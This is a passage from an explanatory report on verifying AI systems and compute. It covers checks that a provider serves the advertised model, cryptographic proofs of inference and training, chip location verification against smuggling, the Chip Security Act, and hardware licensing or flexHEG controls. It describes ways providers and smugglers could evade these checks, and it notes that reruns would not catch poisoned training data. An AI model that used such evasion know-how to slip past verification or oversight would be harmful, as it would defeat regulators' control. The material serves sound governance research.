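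A provider can also release extra data with its answers. The scheme in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) compares this data with a reference from the uncompressed model. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of honest samples, the scheme caught nearly all samples from quantized models in many tests on models with 3 to 7 billion weights. But for a model with 1.5 billion weights and mild, 8-bit quantization, it caught only 11% of samples on maths questions and 4% on coding questions.

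Karvonen and colleagues get more out of ordinary text by controlling the randomness. A language model gives every possible next token a score, *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>. Most serving software then adds random noise *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, multiplied by a setting *T* called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *T g*<sub>*i*</sub>

If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise to each token's score. The verifier runs the provider's reply through her own copy of the model and finds the token she would have picked at each position. Where the provider's token differs, she records the gap between the two tokens' totals. An honest provider's tokens match hers more than 98% of the time, and most of the mismatches are near-ties. If the provider used a different model, the gaps are larger and more frequent.

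This method, Token-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Detecting milder compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method adds no overhead for the provider, and the verifier can process a finished reply three to five times faster than a model can write one. It also resists a trick that defeats simpler tests, adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its text looks about as predictable as the original's.

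The method worked less well when the provider and verifier used different hardware. For one of the three models tested, the standard version of the method could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Some software that an honest provider might use also produced differences as large as those from compression, so someone has to decide which software is acceptable. The verifier also needs a copy of the weights, so ordinary customers of closed models can't run the check themselves.

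Comparing the model's internal values takes much less text. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, has the provider compress these values into a short fingerprint, and it detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But a provider could write the reply with a cheap model, run the finished text through the advertised one, and send a genuine fingerprint. This could save money if the cheap model costs very little, because the paper's speed figures suggest that processing finished text costs a third to a fifth as much as writing it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would save nothing, since the provider still has to run the advertised model.

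*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a way to check a model's run without holding its weights. The provider commits to every internal value from the run, then reveals a small selection for the verifier to recalculate. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. But checking so few values can miss a small change, and each check reveals some of the weights.

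### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof can cover the whole calculation and keep the weights secret. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights *W*. With each answer *y*, it sends a proof that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *x* is the prompt, *r* is the random seed and *F* is the calculation the model performs.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. A language model mostly multiplies matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that *AB* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the multiplication the ordinary way takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers *v* and check that *A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*, which takes only 3*n*<sup>2</sup>. If the provider and verifier both work with remainders after division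 by a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

Proof systems apply random checks to every step of the model's computation. The provider first commits to all the intermediate values, then hashes those commitments to generate the random challenges for these checks, so it cannot choose easy ones. In a zero-knowledge system, it also uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals.

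Working with remainders requires whole numbers, so the provider has to replace the model with an integer version that behaves slightly differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the integer version of a model with 32 billion weights picks the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Sums must also stay below *p*, because larger ones wrap round like the hours on a clock, which a cheat could exploit.

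The largest model whose inference has been proved so far is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and researchers at several universities and companies released FlashProve, the system that produced the proof, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

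Anthropic's FlashProve prototype produces proofs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 accelerator, and an ordinary processor checks each proof in about 17 seconds (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The only earlier system to prove answers from the Maverick model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve reaches its speed by processing 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, so each batch takes nearly four minutes. Proving used about 72 times as much accelerator time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. By comparison, attestation on the newest accelerators slows answers by only 1–3%.

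By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the preceding text. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. The system does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as if it were complete. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the computer-checked protocol and the running code all match.

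Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where it stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model took 92.5 seconds on one accelerator. Across three models, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

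A provider could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of replies. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one reply in 1,000 adds about 7% to the bill. The customer would have to choose the sample after receiving the replies. Otherwise, the provider could use the advertised model only for the replies it expects to prove. The provider would also have to serve the integer version of the model to everyone, because the normal version's replies might not match the integer version's.

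In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) considers this mismatch a fundamental flaw in such systems and proposes proofs about the model that providers already run. After each reply, the provider proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation are correct to within normal rounding error. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the heavy computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proving about 6.6 times as expensive. Song argues that the most likely frauds, such as switching to a cheaper model for a whole reply, affect far more than half of the computation. That may be true today, but a provider that knows the limit can design a fraud to stay under it.

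### What it costs to check a training run

A proof of training also has to cover how the software corrects the weights over a vast number of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 130.6 seconds to prove a 512-token sample for a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the operations that its proof covers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, one machine would need about 120,000 years to prove 15 trillion tokens for the 13-billion-weight model, and the largest Llama 3.1 model is 31 times that size.

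Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of a training run for that model, which has 405 billion weights, at about $100 million. The table compares ways of checking such a run. Nobody has proved training on this scale, so the middle rows generously assume that it takes no more computation than proving answers with Sable or FlashProve, which takes 41 to 94 times the original computation. The last row uses an estimate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite from earlier work, 500,000 times the original computation.

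| Check | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun 1% | 0.01 × $100 million | $1 million |
| Rerun everything | 1 × $100 million | $100 million |
| Prove 1%, at the cost of proving answers | 0.01 × 41 to 94 × $100 million | $41–94 million |
| Prove everything, at the cost of proving answers | 41 to 94 × $100 million | $4.1–9.4 billion |
| Prove everything, at the earlier estimate | 500,000 × $100 million | $50 trillion |

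Proving 1% of the run could therefore cost nearly as much as rerunning all of it. The extra money keeps the weights and data hidden from the auditor. If she can work in a data centre that both sides trust, rerunning is much better value. Making the original run deterministic, so that she can require the rerun to match it exactly, would add roughly $2–8 million.

The auditor also has to decide how finely to divide the 1% of the run that she repeats. Suppose the developer faked 1% of the run. If the transcript has 1,000 segments and she reruns ten, she has a 90% chance of missing the fraud, by the same formula as for sampling chips. If it has 100,000 segments and she reruns 1,000, the chance falls below 0.01%. But 100,000 copies of the weights would fill 81 petabytes, so the developer would want her to choose segments during training so that it can delete the other checkpoints, as in *SciCheck*.

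Even rerunning 1,000 randomly chosen segments gives an auditor only a 1% chance of catching a fraud confined to one segment. A developer could exploit this by joining the record of a harmless run to the weights of a different model, leaving a single false step where they meet. That step would probably be a large jump, which the auditor could find by measuring the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints. She should therefore rerun the segments with the largest jumps as well as a random sample.

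Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen steps of a run. Devices on the network cables between servers would record hashes of the traffic, so that the developer could not invent the whole computation afterwards. The proofs would use the accelerator's own number format, so they would not need an integer version. They estimate that this would add $2–10 million to a $100 million run, not counting the cost of producing the proofs, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design still has 13 unsolved problems. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that, like Maverick, use only some of their weights for each token, although many leading models depend on both techniques.

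### Undeclared runs and unsafe models

A developer can provide a perfect transcript of one training run while hiding another. To show that it has no secret runs, it has to account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The developer provides verifiable records of all its work, and the auditor checks that the total computation matches the capacity of the developer's data centres.

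Small gaps in these records matter at a large company. If a developer with 100,000 accelerators accounts for 95% of their time, the missing 5% equals 5,000 accelerators working continuously. Meta used about 31 million accelerator-hours to train its 405-billion-weight model, so those 5,000 could repeat that run in less than nine months. The records also cover only the chips the auditor knows about, so finding hidden data centres requires other methods.

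None of these methods shows that a model is safe. If somebody slipped poisoned examples into the training data, rerunning the training would reproduce the poisoned model exactly, and FlashProve would still prove that its answers came from the committed weights.

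## Chips that report their location

A developer can account for every chip it has declared and still keep others in a building that nobody inspects, so inspectors also need to know where chips are. The United States has a more immediate reason to locate chips, because smugglers keep getting its most advanced AI chips into China despite a ban on selling them there. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed that chips prove roughly where they are by answering messages from servers at known locations.

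### Smuggled chips and rented chips

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that the company grew rich by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

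Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, also has no reliable way to tell where chips end up after the first export. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 accelerators into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

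Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, sells Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify their users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Location reports would not reveal these rentals, because the chip stays in the same place whoever is using it.

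### Measuring distance by delay

GPS is a poor way to locate these chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals instead use distance bounding, which measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, the same kind of key it uses to sign reports about its software, and sends back the signature. If the reply arrives after a time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

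*d* ≤ *vt*/2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. In 10 milliseconds they can cover 2,000 km, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,000 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

The chip cannot sign the number before it arrives, and its owner cannot make light travel faster, so a distant chip cannot appear close. A nearby chip can appear distant, because busy routers, indirect cables and slow processors all delay the reply. A chip 300 km away might take 10 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The landmark can narrow this range by sending many messages and using the fastest reply. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle on the map, so when several landmarks are used, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

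A cautious verifier should allow for radio links, whose signals travel at nearly 300,000 km/s. A 10-millisecond reply then shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. This is still precise enough for many export cases. Kuala Lumpur is nearly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan. Hanoi is much harder, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. To rule out China, a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in less than a millisecond, and a chip's small security processor may take longer than that to compute a signature.

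In 1993, the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a way to keep the slow signature out of the timed part. The chip picks a secret string of random bits, *r*, and sends the landmark a commitment to it. The landmark then sends its own random string, *c*, and times the reply. The chip replies with *r* ⊕ *c*, which it computes in almost no time by flipping each bit of *c* where *r* has a 1. Afterwards, the chip reveals *r* and signs a record of the exchange. A machine placed near the landmark to answer for a distant chip would have to guess *r*, and with 128 bits its chance of success is 2<sup>−128</sup>.

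Location checks work only if the key stays inside the chip. The landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the key, so a smuggler who copies it onto an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can pass every test while the chip runs in Shenzhen. This is a realistic worry, because the TEE.fail attack cheaply extracted such keys from Intel servers. If every accelerator has its own key, though, the smuggler has to repeat the extraction for each one, which makes large shipments more expensive to hide.

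A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected. The regulator then knows that the chip has stopped responding, but not whether it is in China, in a warehouse or broken.

### What CSET recommends

In September 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the available methods in *Tracking AI Chips*. It judged each method on whether a regulator can verify the result, how accurate and tamper-resistant the method is, and how easily the regulator can repeat the check. Timed messages (pings) and physical inspections did best. The weaker options included other electronic ways of locating chips, inventory software, video inspections, and asking owners to mail in chips for examination.

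CSET recommends using pings routinely and sending inspectors to investigate suspicious results. Pings are cheaper than inspections and become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows. But if a system covers a million chips and 0.1% of them go silent each month for innocent reasons, inspectors will still have 1,000 false leads a month to investigate.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost of its system "feasible but non-trivial". The two assessments do not necessarily conflict, because CSET's system also needs inspectors.

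CSET concludes that location checks would help generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that people have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. It recommends that regulators let companies try different methods before BIS considers requiring any of them. It also wants one organisation to track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. IAPS also recommends combining pings with a central register of chips. Without a register, a regulator could learn that a chip is in Thailand but not whether it is supposed to be there.

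An interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* suggests a less intrusive method, in which systems in the same data centre regularly check that their neighbours are still there. A smuggler would then have to move all of them together. This would expose the theft of a few servers, but not the diversion of a whole shipment before installation.

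### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that can provide some of this information. In December 2025, it announced a service, later named Fleet Intelligence, that helps customers monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their accelerators. Installing it was optional. Nvidia stressed that the chips themselves contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

The service became generally available for free in 2026. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them. According to Nvidia, the agent can read data but cannot change a machine's settings. The service works with Hopper chips such as the H100 and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It offers attestation only on the newer two, where it checks each chip's signed measurements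 daily or on request.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool, which lets them show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 accelerators, fewer than some single data centres contain, and that its staff would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Bloomberg saw the new policy as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*).

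Some honest customers may welcome the tool. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would gladly install it if this helped customers get approval for chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that the new export rules would slow business with customers who had already passed background checks.

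The requirement leaves out many possible smugglers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, lists university purchases among the ways restricted chips still reach China. A university that buys its own servers is not a neocloud, so the requirement does not cover it.

### What the agent's source code shows

Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so a customer worried that the tool might spy on its work can read what the program collects. The customer can also save sample output on its own machine to see what the agent would send to Nvidia. If the build is reproducible, the customer can check that the installed program matches the published code. Nvidia describes hash and signature checks for a companion program that queries the service, but these don't show that the program was built from its source code.

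The customer cannot see how Nvidia's cloud service stores the data or decides that a location looks wrong. The customer also relies on Nvidia's closed firmware and reference values for the signed measurements, as in confidential computing, and on an Nvidia server to compare the measurements with the reference values.

Publishing the agent helps an export inspector much less, because the agent runs on a server that the customer controls. A dishonest customer could change the program to send false readings. On the newer chips, a signature makes the accelerator's identity and firmware hard to fake, but Nvidia does not describe the other readings as signed.

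A signed report also doesn't show where the chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses data from the server and communication delays to judge location. Nvidia's technical description doesn't mention a timed challenge that the accelerator itself must answer. If the service measures only the delay to a server, a smuggler could keep that server in Malaysia and use it to relay genuine signed reports from an accelerator in China. Preventing this would require the accelerator itself to answer a timed challenge.

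Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it could lose sales by reporting its own customers. CSET recommends that an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of checking. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes a bipartisan group of eight House sponsors. The bill's original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification" on advanced chips before export.

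The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It would require a "chip security mechanism" that can, as far as practicable, reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds of mechanism, including pings, inspections and written assurances from companies. These assurances are also called attestations, although chips don't sign them.

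| Mechanism | What it checks | Whom the regulator has to trust | How a smuggler could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | The inspectors | Move the chips after the visit, or bring them back for it |
| Company assurance | The company's own records | The company and its customers | Lie, or deceive the company |
| Pings | Where each chip's key is | The chip's maker and whoever runs the landmarks | Copy the key, or take the chip offline |

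Serial number labels are easy to fake, so inspectors could combine these methods by having the chips in front of them sign random numbers.

That March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It was fair to call them untested, since no regulator had used pings to track chips whose owners might want to hide them. The claim that they might be infeasible was less convincing, because Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips. However, Google controls its data centres, so its system doesn't have to work against a dishonest owner.

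Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia was less doubtful in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But his account is more believable because Nvidia decided later in November to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

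Opponents also argue that location checks could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could exploit the new functions, and Nvidia has said that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). Any program that answers outside messages does give attackers something new to probe, but it need not be secret. If Nvidia published the code, including the part that runs on the chip, independent experts could review it.

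Supporters sometimes overstate the bill's protections. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars interpreting the law as requiring one.

Other critics find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version describes inspections as "periodic". If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can prepare the site, so visits need to be random or at very short notice. But the wording does not rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could insist on them.

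Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. The March version extended the deadline for the basic requirement from 180 days to one year, and did the same for a rule on reporting diversion and tampering. Commerce would have two years to study stronger mechanisms, up from one, and could take another two to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and the stronger ones until December 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. The March version also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a register of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, which would fill the gap that CSET and IAPS identified.

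In early December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. House Republicans released the final text on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on it that week.

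## Chips that enforce rules, and agreements between rival states

A location check can show a regulator that a chip has gone missing, but it can't stop whoever has the chip from using it. Some researchers therefore want AI chips to stop working unless their owners have current permission to run them. Similar hardware could help rival states check that neither is breaking an agreement to limit AI. In both cases, it matters a great deal who gives the permission.

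### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip does a set amount of work and then stops until its owner loads a new licence. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can request the licence by email and carry it to the machine on a disk.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that needs only new firmware. Each licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which an H100 running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under a week.

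When the chip starts, it checks that the licence contains the chip's own identity number, a serial number higher than any it has used before, and a plausible allowance. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key in its firmware. If these checks pass, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and begins work. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

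An expiring licence works better than a remote "stop" command because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND that slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it completely. Intel already sells a technically similar service that unlocks extra features in processors its customers own.

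An owner could try to avoid the licence check by loading older firmware. Many chips prevent this with a counter that can only go up, and reject any firmware with a lower version number. A similar counter can stop owners from reusing licences. It works by permanently burning tiny fuses, and Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences, or 25 years with three-month licences. But with the longer licences, a thief could use a stolen chip for up to three months.

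Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support the scheme within a year, and wrote that the H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. The firmware would also have to be free of serious mistakes, because one flawed release with a valid signature could let owners escape the check permanently. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it released a test driver that accidentally removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its graphics cards.

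Firmware also offers limited protection against someone with physical access. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker can briefly disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that it accepts firmware its maker never signed.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making such attacks harder by building thousands of separate licence checks into future chips. Each check would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 checks would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each would control an essential part of the chip, so defeating one would not be enough. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against voltage attacks.

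### A processor that supervises the accelerator

A licence of this kind treats all computations alike, but a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) could allow some and block others. The design places a small guarantee processor beside the accelerator and seals both inside a secure enclosure. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne favour building this processor into the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which other companies can replace without redesigning the accelerator.

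One possible rule is a limit on the total computation that goes into a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of the chips that contributed to its data, with the number of operations each one performed, and attaches the list to any data it sends. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries for A and B, the guarantee processor counts A's work only once and gets the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips is only about 30 megabytes.

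If the next step would exceed the limit, the guarantee processor blocks it. A developer might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as new training data. To prevent this, an auditor could approve incoming data, or the system could delay it. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take more than two years.

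Sensors in the enclosure, such as a fine mesh of wires in its walls, detect anyone trying to break in. The device then erases its secret keys so that nobody can use them to forge reports. A stricter version also destroys the accelerator by blowing fuses inside it or sending a surge of voltage through it. The enclosure must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, far more than is produced by the small security devices that such enclosures usually protect. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably break into the best enclosures today, although nobody knows what this would cost per chip.

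Some violations would get past even a perfect device. A model that searches software for flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A developer could also divide a large system into several smaller models, each below the limit, and send each question to the most suitable one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says this would probably make the system less capable, and suggests setting limits low enough to account for the tactic.

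### How close the hardware is

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware by readiness. Where a mechanism has easier and harder versions, Ansari rates them separately. The table gives examples of each rating.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, export controls, cloud providers' records, rough monitoring of power use |
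| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG reports, hardware off-switches, licences that chips enforce |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, limits built into chips on how many can work together |

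The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are mostly in the bottom two rows. Petrie's one-year estimate for licensing doesn't contradict Ansari's rating, because Petrie had a cheap first version in mind, while Ansari assumed attackers with physical access to the chip. A few ratings may already be too low. Ansari marked down trusted execution environments partly because they could protect only one accelerator at a time, but servers with eight protected Blackwell accelerators now exist.

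No complete flexHEG device exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use, which can help show what kind of work the accelerator is doing. They estimate that a separate project costing $10–100 million could have a version ready for existing servers in two to four years, if it fits them without much redesign. Building the guarantee processor into new accelerators would take longer. They estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years in total for the designs to change and older chips to become obsolete.

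### Who may sign the updates

Rules for AI chips will need to change as the technology does, so a guarantee processor has to accept updates. It installs an update only if the right parties have signed it. To stop owners from ignoring a stricter rule, the device shuts down if it goes too long, perhaps three months, without an update. The people who hold the signing keys can therefore change what every chip is allowed to do, and can shut down all the chips by not signing any updates.

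A single government could act fastest, for example by refusing licences for smuggled chips or halting large training runs after a dangerous discovery. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" for this reason. But a government could use the same power against a domestic critic or a foreign rival, and companies abroad would depend on its goodwill.

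The chip's maker already signs its firmware and could easily sign licences too. Petrie advises against letting the maker decide who gets a licence, because it might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. The maker could instead deliver licences signed by a regulator. The regulator would still depend on the maker, because anyone with the firmware key can release firmware without the licence check, so that key needs as much protection as the regulator's own. The maker must also obey the government of its home country.

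Several parties can share control of a device's updates if the device requires signatures from at least *k* of *n* approved signers. Each signs the hash of the update, and the device counts the valid signatures. If the rule is five of seven, any five can impose an update on the other two, and any three can block one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto, which requires every signature. A veto protects each state from updates imposed by the others, but no rule can then be stricter than the least worried signer will accept.

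If any signer can veto updates and each update expires, one signer could also make the whole world's chips stop working by refusing every new update. A state that had secretly removed the restrictions from its own chips would benefit most. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old rules when the signers can't agree on new ones. But a majority could then publicly sign stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. The chips could report which rules they are running, though a state might evade this check by claiming that some of its chips had been lost.

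Operating licences need a different arrangement. If a chip needs a licence from every state in a group, any one of them can shut it down. Accepting a licence from any one of them protects a country from a hostile supplier, because the chip stops only if they all refuse, but it also lets a single sympathetic government keep a violator's chips running.

Devices could also permanently guarantee a minimum set of uses. Small groups of chips, and models that the signers had approved as safe, would keep working whatever happened to the licences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares these guarantees to a bill of rights. But if the permanent rules contained a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a correction.

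### Why the proposers want an open design

The flexHEG proposers want the guarantee processor's design and code to be open source for much the same reason as Buterin: states that distrust each other could each check the device for back doors. Other chip makers could also copy the design into their own products.

Publication may not expose a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) weakened two published encryption standards. They recommend that rival states design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't do that, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different answers. Either side could then disable the device by making its processor give a wrong answer. With three processors, the device could use the answer that at least two of them gave.

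Openness also rules out some useful checks. Power use and network traffic can suggest whether a chip is training a model, but a developer who can read the program that checks them can adjust the work until it passes. An open device needs rules that still work when everyone knows them, such as a count of operations. Publishing the design shows who holds the keys, but leaves those parties with the same power to use them.

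### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain possible back doors and submit documents. According to TRT World, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

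Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would allow remote control. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that the summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

In its quoted statement, the regulator identified no specific flaw in the H20. But Chinese officials couldn't easily test Nvidia's denial, because the firmware is closed and only Nvidia can sign it. The episode shows how American proposals can damage trust in American chips before anyone has built what they propose.

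NVIDIA went further in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues against adding such controls at all. The company says that hospitals and air traffic systems use its chips, and warns that a built-in off-switch would give attackers a single target. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device that gave the American government access to users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it made users trust the technology less.

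Besides the open design, the flexHEG proposers offer several answers:

- The mechanism would go only into specialised AI chips, not personal devices.
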